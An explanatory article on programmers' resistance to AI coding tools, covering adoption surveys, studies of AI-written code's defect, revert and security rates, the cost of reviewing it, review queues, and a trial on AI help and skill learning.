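# Why programmers resist AI coding tools: the enjoyment of coding, the burden of review, and the automation of their own work

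## The tools, the work they change, and who objects

Some programmers resist AI coding tools, which use a large language model (LLM) to write or change code. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce new text or code on request. The resistance grew as the tools spread after 2021, and it ranges from refusing to use them to using them daily while complaining a lot. The usual reply is that programmers spent decades automating other people's work and cannot complain now that their own is being automated. Judging either side takes some idea of what programmers do all day, because the tools greatly change some parts of the job and leave others alone.

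### One bug fix, done three ways

Suppose an online shop's customers complain that their discount codes fail. When they copy a code from an email, they often copy a blank space with it, and the shop's software rejects the code because the extra space keeps it from matching.

A programmer fixing this by hand typically starts with a complaint written up by customer support and tries to reproduce the fault on her own machine. This takes a while, because the discount code works when she types it in. Once she thinks to paste it, she finds the part of the shop's software that checks discounts, reads enough of the surrounding code to see what else depends on it, and adds one line that strips spaces from both ends of whatever the customer entered. She also writes a test, a short program that enters a discount code with a stray space and checks that the shop accepts it, and runs it with all the older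 tests in case her change broke something.

Then she submits a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that needs approval before it joins the shared code. A colleague does the code review, which is the reading and approval of a pull request by someone other than its author, or by a program. The colleague asks whether the shop's phone app has the same fault. It does, so she moves her line to a spot that serves both the website and the app, and the colleague merges the pull request (accepts it into the shared code). She spent most of the morning working out what the line should be and where to put it, and less than a minute typing it.

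AI coding tools first reached large numbers of programmers as line completion, which changes only the typing. When a programmer fixing a bug starts a new line, the tool shows a guess at the rest in grey, and she either accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. She still reproduces the bug, finds the right place to change the code and chooses the fix, and she knows why the new line is there.

A coding agent is an AI coding tool that carries out a whole task by itself. With one, the programmer pastes in the customer's complaint and adds a sentence of instruction. The agent searches the code, settles on a cause, makes the edit, writes a test, runs all the tests, tries again if any fail, and opens a pull request with a description. People still decide that the fault is worth fixing and judge whether the fix is right. But judging the fix is harder, because the programmer used to come to understand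 a change by making it, and now she has to understand it by reading code she did not write. Suppose the agent stripped the spaces only on the website's checkout page. Every test passes, including the agent's own, but the phone app keeps rejecting codes with spaces until somebody remembers that it needs the fix too.

There are stages in between. In *Survey Questions*, the questionnaire of Google's DORA research programme on software delivery, respondents report separately on predictive text, chat, a "collaborative" mode in which the AI makes broad, coordinated changes, and an agent mode that may work without direct oversight. Most people who use agents supervise them. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026 for *Agents on a leash* (2026). Of these, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended, and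 60% block them from making unapproved changes to a system. Developers also hand over some steps more than others. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who work with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on.

### How fast the tools changed

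Our World in Data, an online publisher of statistics, puts AI use among professional developers at zero for 2020, because the first mainstream coding assistants reached them in 2021. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, produces the best-known measure of AI progress since then. Its researchers work out how long each of a set of software tasks would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

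Public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, about twelve. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. That is faster than the doubling time of around seven months that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

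The trend is more reliable than the hour estimates. Cotra, who works at METR, gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours around the twelve-hour estimate. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

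Even taken at face value, a 27-hour horizon means about a 50% chance of success on work of that length, and it covers only tasks with answers that researchers can check. The discount-code fix took the programmer a morning, so it falls well inside the range. But automatic checks miss problems like the forgotten phone app unless someone thought to write a test for them.

So it matters when an objector last tried the tools, and which ones. Someone who gave up on them in the spring of 2025 was using models that succeeded about half the time on tasks of about an hour's work. Likewise, a manager who saw an impressive demonstration last week may be wrong to assume that the team's complaints last year were baseless at the time.

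### Refusing, using reluctantly, and using while complaining

People tend to lump three groups together as resisters. Some programmers do not use the tools at all. Others use them reluctantly, out of habit, pressure or a sense that everyone else does. A third group uses them willingly but still criticises them. Resistance looks marginal if only the first group is counted, but widespread if every complaint is. Other developers, by contrast, now decline to work without AI.

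The most-quoted figures on how many programmers use AI tools come from Stack Overflow's yearly survey. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84% of respondents were "using or planning to use" AI tools, which combines 79% who used them with 5% who only planned to. The 2026 figure, 83%, counts only users, so it is comparable to the 79%. Comparing it with the 84% would wrongly suggest that adoption has stalled. Use was 44% in 2023 and 62% in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026).

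The 79% and 83% figures are not directly comparable either, because Stack Overflow changed its question. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the survey asked until 2025 about AI tools "in your development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and listed kinds of tool to tick. Someone who uses a chatbot for emails but never for code could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The table shows both years. Its 2026 attitude and trust figures come from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which received 30,903 responses from 169 countries.

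| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 79% | 83% (new wording) |
| Use or plan to use | 84% | no matching figure |
| Favourable view of using them | 60% | 62% |
| Unfavourable view | 20% | 22% |
| Trust | 33% trust the accuracy of the output, 46% distrust it | 87% trust it for at least some purposes, 12% do not trust it for most work tasks |

Most of the jump in the trust row, from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, may come from a change in the question's wording, though Stack Overflow presents it as a "huge increase". In 2025 respondents placed themselves on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 they chose among conditions, and by far the most popular answer, at 48%, was that they trust the output when they can easily verify it. A wary programmer who checks everything might well have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 but would count among the 87% in 2026. The better guide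 to 2026 is the 6.6% who trust AI for many tasks, including important decisions.

The respondents also chose to take part, and Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list, so regular visitors are more likely to see it. In 2026, 64% of respondents visited the site less often for simple questions, which suggests that the programmers who have switched most completely to AI may be missing from the sample. On the other hand, people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and a change of two or three percentage points from year to year is weak evidence of a real change.

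With those cautions, about one respondent in six used no AI tool at work in 2026. In the April survey, which also included students and executives, the share was 21%. Experienced developers are slightly more likely not to use AI tools. In 2025, 16.5% of developers with more than ten years of work experience neither used them nor planned to, compared with 12.3% of those in their first five years. The difference is real but too small to support the idea that experienced developers refuse to learn.

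Reluctant users are harder to identify. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that use was rising while trust fell. By 2026, 71% of people who used AI every day viewed it favourably, and the other 29% were neutral, unsure or hostile. Some of them presumably have no choice about using it, but the figures do not separate them from people who are merely lukewarm.

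The third group is large. In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% complained that debugging AI-written code takes longer. In 2026, nearly 59% named a reason for deliberately avoiding AI at work or in their studies, according to Antipov (2026), *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab. Since 83% use the tools, if the same people had answered both questions, at least 42% of them would be users who also avoid AI for some things. The most common reason, at 17.1%, was fear of losing professional skills or of training one's own replacement. Unfortunately, a single answer covered both fears, though a programmer can have one without the other.

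### What non-users give as their reasons

Two surveys from 2025 asked people who don't use AI tools to explain why in their own words. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) questioned 868 scientists who write programs for their research, nearly all at American universities, in July and August. Those who had never tried AI tools, or had tried them and given up, wrote 210 answers, which the researchers sorted into themes. Some answers fell under more than one theme.

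The most common reasons were self-reliance and ethics, with 45 answers each. The self-reliance answers were about the tools stopping people from learning to program properly; one respondent wrote, "I prefer to understand the code I am writing". The ethical answers were mostly about the environmental impact of AI, and some were about the conduct of AI companies or the use of copyrighted work in training. The next most common reasons were doing too little programming to bother with the tools (42), finding that they saved no time (41) and finding them inaccurate (40). Only nine people mentioned enjoying writing code.

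Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed working software professionals in 38 countries between May and November for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. Of the 204 respondents, 38 gave reasons for not using the tools. About 23% of those 38 (roughly nine people) lacked the skills or the time to learn, 21% saw no need, and 19% thought the tools were not good enough. Another 13% cited security concerns, and 10% cited a regulation or company policy. The paper gives an interval of less than one point for the 23% figure, but that interval reflects only variation within the sample. The usual margin for a random sample of this size would be about 13 points either way, so the order of the top reasons could easily be different in another group.

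Some of these reasons are more dated than others. Among the scientists who did use AI, 391 of 609 relied mainly on ChatGPT and only 17 on Claude Code or Cursor, which can work as agents, so those who gave up had probably been copying code out of a chat window. Their judgments of speed and accuracy may not apply to a coding agent in late 2026. Better models do not remove the wish to understand one's own code or the objection to AI's energy use.

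Neither list has a category for managers forcing people to use the tools or for losing one's job. The first is missing because the researchers asked only non-users for their reasons, and a programmer who gives in to an employer's demand is a user. As for job loss, most of the scientists do not program for a living, and although the professionals do, Giray and colleagues found only moderate concern about a shrinking job market even in the full sample.

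Objections about energy use or copyright apply to all kinds of AI, but four others concern programmers' own work. Finding and fixing errors in the output uses up the time the tools save. The tools take over writing code, which many programmers enjoy, and leave them to check it, which fewer enjoy. Employers require even people who do good work without the tools to use them. And if the tools let each programmer produce more, employers may want fewer programmers or pay them less.

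## How often AI-written code is wrong

Programmers complain that checking AI-written code uses up the time it saves. Whether they are right depends on how often the code is wrong. Published findings range from no worse than human-written code to insecure three times out of four, and much of that range comes from what the researchers chose to count. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error, how many attempts were made, how human-written code did on the same measure, and which models wrote the code. Some of the best-known figures have no human comparison, and many describe tools from 2025 or earlier.

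### Rejected suggestions and rejected pull requests

With line completion, the easiest thing to count is how often programmers turn a suggestion down. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put acceptance at around 22–30%. The rejected suggestions aren't all wrong, because programmers also ignore a suggestion when they already know what they want to type, and ignoring it takes only a glance. Another study cited in the paper found that developers keep 52% of suggestions after review, so the rate varies a lot with the method.

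Studies of coding agents usually count the pull requests that maintainers did not merge. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in public projects. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them, ranging from 84% for documentation to 64% for bug fixes and 55% for changes meant to make software run faster. In a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, 228 closed without any meaningful review, 142 duplicated work that existed elsewhere, and 99 failed the project's automatic tests or build. Only 34 contained code that reviewers judged incorrect or incomplete.

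In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) included only pull requests with human comments. Maintainers had rejected 37% of these. The researchers read 353 of the rejections and found that the agent had clearly failed in 35.7%, that 31.2% had workflow causes, such as someone else having already made the change, and that 33.1% had no visible reason. So about 13% of all the pull requests with human comments were rejected because the agent clearly failed. The share rises to about 25% if every unexplained rejection was also due to agent failure.

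Some rejections reflect how people use agents. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request that maintainers turned down for being too large came from an agent. Others failed because the agent had no access to private data or code it needed. The fairest comparison is between pull requests by the same people for the same projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one such comparison, in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those people wrote themselves.

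Code can be merged without being correct. Of 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79% were merged without any visible request for changes or correction by a reviewer. Some presumably needed no changes, and others may not have been read closely by anyone.

### Defects found in review, and reverts

The claim that AI-written code has 1.7 times as many defects as human code comes from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. Its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* compared 320 pull requests co-written with AI and 150 written by people alone. It found 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*.

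CodeRabbit used its own scheme for classifying issues, and it benefits if there are many to find. It also counted issues per pull request, so longer pull requests would have more issues even if each line were equally good. But ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports that CodeRabbit's David Loker admitted it was difficult to confirm which code AI had written. If some of the "human-only" pull requests contained AI code, the real gap is larger than the reported one.

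A revert, in which maintainers undo a merged change, is stronger evidence because somebody cared enough to remove the code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) took merged pull requests dating from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed them for 90 days.

| Who wrote the pull request | Merged | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
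| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would explain. Copilot had by far the lowest merge rate, yet maintainers reverted its merged work about as often as human work, so a low merge rate is a poor guide to the quality of the merged code. The gap between Codex and Devin may not reflect quality, because people choose which agent gets which job and may give Codex the safer ones.

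Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later commits (saved changes to the code) to the same main file. This method misses cases where someone rewrote the code without describing it as a revert, and it may count reverts of other changes to that file.

### Security flaws

Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) describes a test by Veracode, which sells software security tools. Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, and when a task offered a secure and an insecure way to write the code, the models used the insecure way 45% of the time. This widely repeated figure doesn't mean that 45% of AI-written code is insecure, because most code a programmer writes in a day involves no such choice. The figure also doesn't show how often people would have chosen the insecure way on the same tasks.

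Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55%, which Veracode presents as a sign that security has stalled. But that average covers every model it has tested over the years, so a few good new ones could hardly change it. The results for the 11 new models are a better guide, though only slightly more encouraging. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time, and six passed 50–53% of the time.

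The newest agents also often write working but insecure code on harder tests. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), researchers at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, which makes its own AI models, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They asked for working features without mentioning security. Six leading agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the strongest, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. Every task comes from a place where a flaw once got into real software, so typical tasks at work are less risky.

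*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five leading agents on C and C++ projects and found that they copied security flaws from the surrounding code. They produced secure results less often when that code was flawed than when it was clean, with a gap of 25% to 49%. Telling the agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security in general, reduced the gap to 11% to 32%. When the agents reviewed the results, they spotted the flaws they had introduced in 69.9% of reviews on average. A separate security review is therefore worth requesting, although it would still miss about three flaws in ten.

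In real projects the difference between agents and people is smaller, and the studies disagree about its direction. Kraishan searched for risky patterns, such as a password written directly into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) scanned commits from 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' commits introduced 14% more security warnings per line than people's, and 51% more of the most severe kind. Xia and Miller's study is probably the better guide because its data are newer and counting per line removes the effect of a change's size.

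### Duplication and upkeep

Code can work when someone merges it and still contain shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier. Programmers call these shortcuts technical debt.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents rewrite things a project already has. It scored how closely new functions in 617 pull requests from one busy Python project, crewAI, matched the meaning of existing ones. The closest match averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, where 1 means the same meaning. Duplicates matter because a programmer who fixes a bug in one copy may not know about the other.

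In 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, reviewers' comments were more often neutral or cheerful, and less often angry or disgusted, when the code came from an AI agent than when it came from a person. Huang and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less wary, though reviewers may also see little point in getting angry at a bot.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. After adoption, warnings from an automatic code scanner rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 42%, relative to the comparison group. Most of the rise in warnings came from the projects having more code, but complexity was still about 9% higher after allowing for growth. Duplicated lines did not rise significantly.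 This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' findings, because the scanner detects blocks of near-identical text, while agents tend to write the same logic in different words.

In the largest study, Liu and colleagues scanned 302,579 commits that carried an explicit AI label, in 6,299 projects, up to March 2026. About 9% added at least one issue, ranging from 7.5% of Copilot's commits to 14.8% of Gemini's. Of all the issues, 89.3% were "code smells", signs of untidy code that may never cause a fault. The AI commits removed slightly more smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. The latest version of the code still contained 22.7% of the issues. The researchers deliberately left out a comparison with human code, because people also use AI without labelling it, so we can't tell whether these figures are high. When they checked a sample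 by hand, about 14% of the flagged issues were not real.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how hard AI-assisted code is to maintain. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the results to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code were not significantly slower than those who inherited the other code, and did not do significantly worse. This is the best design of any of these studies because it measures the effect on the next developer directly, rather than counting features of the code that might cause trouble. It is also the oldest, run in late 2024 before coding agents spread, and a single task can't show technical debt that builds up over months. The lead author works at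 CodeScene, a company whose code-quality score the experiment used.

Xia and Miller followed code for longer and found that, over a year, developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones. But within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines, compared with 2.7% of people's. Overall, agents' lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate than people's, with a margin of error from 5% to 112%. Agents' code also needed more rework, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

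Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, used a similar design on 854,139 lines from 215 projects, merged before August 2025. Their result depended on how they identified bug fixes among later changes. When they sorted changes mainly by keywords in the commit messages, agents' code needed 32% less correction than people's. When LLMs did the sorting, it needed 37% more. Neither difference was statistically significant.

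They also showed how easily such a study can go wrong. They made 22 comparisons across projects between human code and code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the comparisons showed that developers had to change Devin's code sooner. But one commit can rewrite hundreds of lines, so lines from the same project are not independent. Once they allowed for this, three comparisons showed a difference in that direction, about as many as chance alone would produce. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code.

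The LLM's sorting of the commits deserves more weight than the keyword sorting, which agreed poorly with people who read the same commits. So agents' code from 2025 and early 2026 probably needed somewhat more bug fixing than people's, though nobody has established how much more. No one knows yet how often code from models released this autumn will need fixing over six months.

### Why almost-right code is harder to deal with

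Code that fails a test or doesn't run is easy to deal with, because an agent will often notice and try again before anyone looks at it. Code that is almost right is harder to deal with, because it passes the tests and gets merged, and the error turns up later, when whoever merged it has moved on to something else.

Liu and colleagues traced two bugs caused by undefined names. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named value but never defined the name, and the mistake stayed in the code for more than three weeks. In another project, firecrawl, Devin's code used a variable that did not exist, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Both lines look normal to someone skimming, and neither fails until the program runs it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) catalogues 170 cases of security failure in code that had passed its first checks. In ten of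 them, the agent had written a password or secret key into the code, often surrounded by login code that was otherwise correct.

People also review AI-written code less well. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, some practitioners say they have to work out what the code was meant to do before they can check whether it does it. Others say that reviewers approve code faster when it looks professional. Careless code from a colleague often looks careless, which warns the reviewer, and the colleague can explain what she was trying to do.

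As AI coding tools improve and stop making obvious mistakes, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones that tests and a quick reading miss, so the error rate can fall while each error takes longer to find. On the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5 wrote code that worked but was insecure on at least 48% of the tasks. A team that checked only whether the features worked would have accepted all of this insecure code.

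### How a team can measure its own error rate

Averages across hundreds of projects are a poor guide to any one of them. In one project that Rahman and colleagues studied, developers later changed 17% of the lines from supervised agents and 93% of the human lines. In another, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human ones. A team can get a better answer from its own code:

1. Take the pull requests merged over about three months and ask their authors which ones an AI coding tool wrote, because labels miss code that someone pasted in. Note the tool and the model version. Leave out third-party code and files that other programs generate.
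2. Match each AI-written pull request with a human-written one from the same project, of similar size and for the same kind of task, in a part of the code of about the same age. Old, tangled code tends to break whoever changes it.
3. Follow both for at least 90 days, and preferably six months. Record reverts, later bug fixes to the same lines, and faults that reached customers. Also check whether the new code repeats something the project already had.
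4. Have two people judge whether each later change fixed a mistake, without telling them who wrote the original.
5. Count each pull request once. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a single pull request held 42% of all the lines Devin had written, and it alone could tilt a count by lines.
6. Note whether anyone reviewed each pull request before merging, since an unreviewed change that fails is partly a failure of the process.

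By the standard calculation, a team needs about 200 pull requests of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a revert rate of 20% against 10%. To detect 14.5% against 11.5%, the gap between Devin and people in Kraishan's data, it needs about 2,000 of each. A small team will therefore detect only large differences, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two kinds of code are equally good. The team can still learn by reading each failure and asking which test or review question would have caught it.

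## What it costs to check AI-written code

A programmer can work out whether a tool saves her time if she knows how often its code is unusable. The same calculation shows how a tool can speed up its user while slowing down her team.

### The break-even success rate

Each attempt with an AI coding tool takes the time needed to write the prompt, wait for the code and check it. Suppose a programmer throws away every unusable attempt and starts again. If half her attempts are usable, she needs two on average, and if a third are usable, she needs three. So:

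expected time = (prompting + waiting + checking) / success rate

An AI coding tool saves time if the attempts needed to get usable code take less time in total than writing it by hand. The break-even success rate is the share of attempts that must be usable for the two times to be equal, and it equals the time per attempt divided by the time by hand. If a job takes 60 minutes by hand and each attempt takes 20 minutes, the break-even rate is one third. If half the attempts are usable, the programmer spends 40 minutes on average and saves 20. If only a quarter are usable, she spends 80 minutes on average, 20 more than by hand.

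The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. This is often false, because a tool that failed for lack of a fact about the project will keep failing until someone supplies it. A more cautious programmer gives up after one bad attempt and writes the code herself. If half her attempts are usable, she spends 20 minutes on the attempt and, half the time, another 60 writing the code, for an average of 50 minutes. She saves less time than the programmer who keeps trying, but her break-even rate is still one third.

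In *The Futzing Fraction*, the programmer and blogger Glyph (2025) reached the same break-even formula, rearranged and with the tool's price included. Glyph converts the price into working time, adds it to the time per attempt, and divides the total by the time the job takes by hand multiplied by the success rate. The formula is correct, and a result above 1 means the tool costs more than it saves. In Glyph's example, a job takes 45 minutes by hand and 11 minutes per attempt with the tool. The fraction is 0.49 if half the attempts work, 0.98 if a quarter do, and 1.22 if one in five does.

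Glyph also argues that the success rate in practice starts at 50% and falls from there, because people almost always have to prompt more than once. That was plausible for the chat assistants of mid-2025. It is much less plausible for a coding agent that runs the tests and retries before anyone looks at the code, and that can succeed half the time on jobs many hours long. Such an agent should succeed far more than 50% of the time on a 45-minute job, at least at passing automatic tests. As the success rate rises, programmers lose less time to failed attempts and spend most of their remaining time checking.

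Glyph's more durable point is that people who estimate these numbers from memory will overestimate the success rate and underestimate the checking. Losing ten minutes to a useless answer is easy to forget, while saving four hours is a story to tell colleagues, much as gamblers remember their jackpots. Glyph's remedy is to commit to something beforehand, such as a limit on the minutes to spend before giving up. A programmer who wants to test her own complaint, or a manager who doubts it, can also record three things for each job over a few weeks: a guess, made before starting, at how long it would take by hand, the minutes each attempt took, and whether the result was usable. The guess is the least reliable, since nobody repeats the job by hand to check it.

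An attempt also counts as usable if the programmer accepts it by mistake. If one accepted change in twenty later takes four hours to fix, that adds 12 minutes to the average job. Only the time beyond what she would have spent fixing mistakes in her own handwritten code counts against the tool.

### Adding the reviewer

Checking also takes the time of the colleague who reviews the pull request. In a hypothetical example, he needs 10 minutes to review a change the author wrote herself and 35 minutes for one the tool wrote.

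| | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Reviewer | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Team | 70 minutes | 75 minutes |

The author saves 20 minutes, but the extra 25 minutes of review leave the team five minutes behind. The team also needs a higher success rate than she does to break even, because the extra review leaves only 35 of the 60 minutes she had to beat. At 20 minutes per attempt, 20/35 of her attempts have to work, or 57%. At any success rate between 33% and 57%, she can truthfully report that the tool makes her faster even though it slows the team down.

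In this example, review time has to more than triple before it cancels the time the author saved, which is doubtful for an average change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. If review time grew at the same rate, a 10-minute review would take about 11 minutes, and the team would still save time overall. Rounds are a poor measure of time, though, because a reviewer can spend half an hour reading before writing a first comment, and agents replying to the reviewer produced many of the extra rounds. A 35-minute review is most likely when a change is large and its author can't explain it.

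### Why queues grow faster than volume

Even when each review takes no longer than before, authors who finish faster send reviewers more of them. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue:

average time to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A reviewer who can clear five pull requests a day and receives four takes an average of one day to finish each, including its time in the queue. If 4.75 arrive each day, the average rises to four days, so 19% more pull requests make each one take four times as long. The delay grows this much because the reviewer has almost no spare time left to catch up after a busy morning.

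Slower reviews have the same effect. If the reviewer still receives four a day but can clear only 4.25, the wait is again four days. If arrivals rise by 10% and his capacity falls by 10%, the wait is ten days. A team in this position can also shorten the wait a lot if the reviewer gets slightly faster or authors submit slightly less.

In the model, pull requests arrive at random, some take much longer to review than others, and the reviewer works at the same pace however long the queue is. Real reviewers stay late or start approving code they have barely read, so real queues don't grow without limit. If a team's queue stays short while its number of pull requests climbs, reviewers may be spending less time on each one.

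In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code. They found that 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% reported a moderate or significant increase. The researchers looked for some respondents in projects where agents were already active, so the figures are probably higher than among programmers in general.

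### Why reading code is harder than writing it

The reviewer of a finished change has to work out what the author learned by writing it, including which other fixes the author tried and rejected.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described a similar difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over the controls and people stayed on to watch them and step in when something went wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. This let them form predictions and decisions about it, which are more useful in an emergency than a list of readings. Operators who only monitored the computer had no such predictions or decisions ready when they suddenly had to take over.

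Bainbridge also noticed that automation can hide its own failures. A controller that keeps compensating for a fault makes the plant look normal until the fault is too big to correct, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Errors in almost-right code are hard to notice. She also cites an experiment in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. Many programmers now make the same complaint about AI coding tools.

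Her argument fits programming only in part. A plant operator may have seconds to react, whereas a code reviewer can take time to run the code, ask for another test or come back the next day. She also pointed out that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. That limit applies to a programmer who spends all afternoon approving an agent's changes, most of them fine, though hardly to a single careful review. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series, applies her paper to this kind of arrangement, in which agents do office work and a person watches them.

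Bainbridge also argued that knowledge fades without use and that people who learn it only in a classroom don't retain much. The first people to monitor automated plants had been manual operators, and she worried that the plants relied on skills later generations would never acquire. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. For programmers, the equivalent would be to keep writing some code by hand.

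### What the skill trial found

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (January 2026) reported a randomised trial of whether AI help hinders learning. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

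In a trial published by Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on a quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the conclusion is the same. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent as long as 11 minutes composing questions. Anthropic sells AI coding tools and says that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%, so the result was awkward for its business.

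The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors) and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Reviewers need both skills, but debugging, which suffered most, is the skill that catches almost-right code.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant. The four participants who let it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better at learning.

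The trial measured how well people learned something new over about an hour, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss in learning with agents, which require less thought from the user, but they didn't test any agents.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a related effect in 55 students. Those who used AI averaged 0.89 on the programming tasks, against 0.69 for those who didn't. But immediately afterwards, only 48% of the AI users could correctly recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the others. The result may not apply to professionals, and remembering a line is not the same as understanding a program. Still, an author who can't remember what she submitted will struggle to answer a reviewer's questions, leaving the reviewer to find the answers alone.

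### How people review agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at the review records of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers. A person took part in reviewing the other 15.9%.

Those figures overstate how readily people accept agents' work without review, because much of the effect comes from which projects the pull requests went to. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 71.1% of the agents' had a review on record, against 65.5% of the people's. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment.

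Instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% on people's. Among reviewed pull requests, people alone reviewed 25.2% of the human-written ones and 8.1% of the agents'. Reviewing an agent's change therefore often means directing the agent, which is work the author would once have done.

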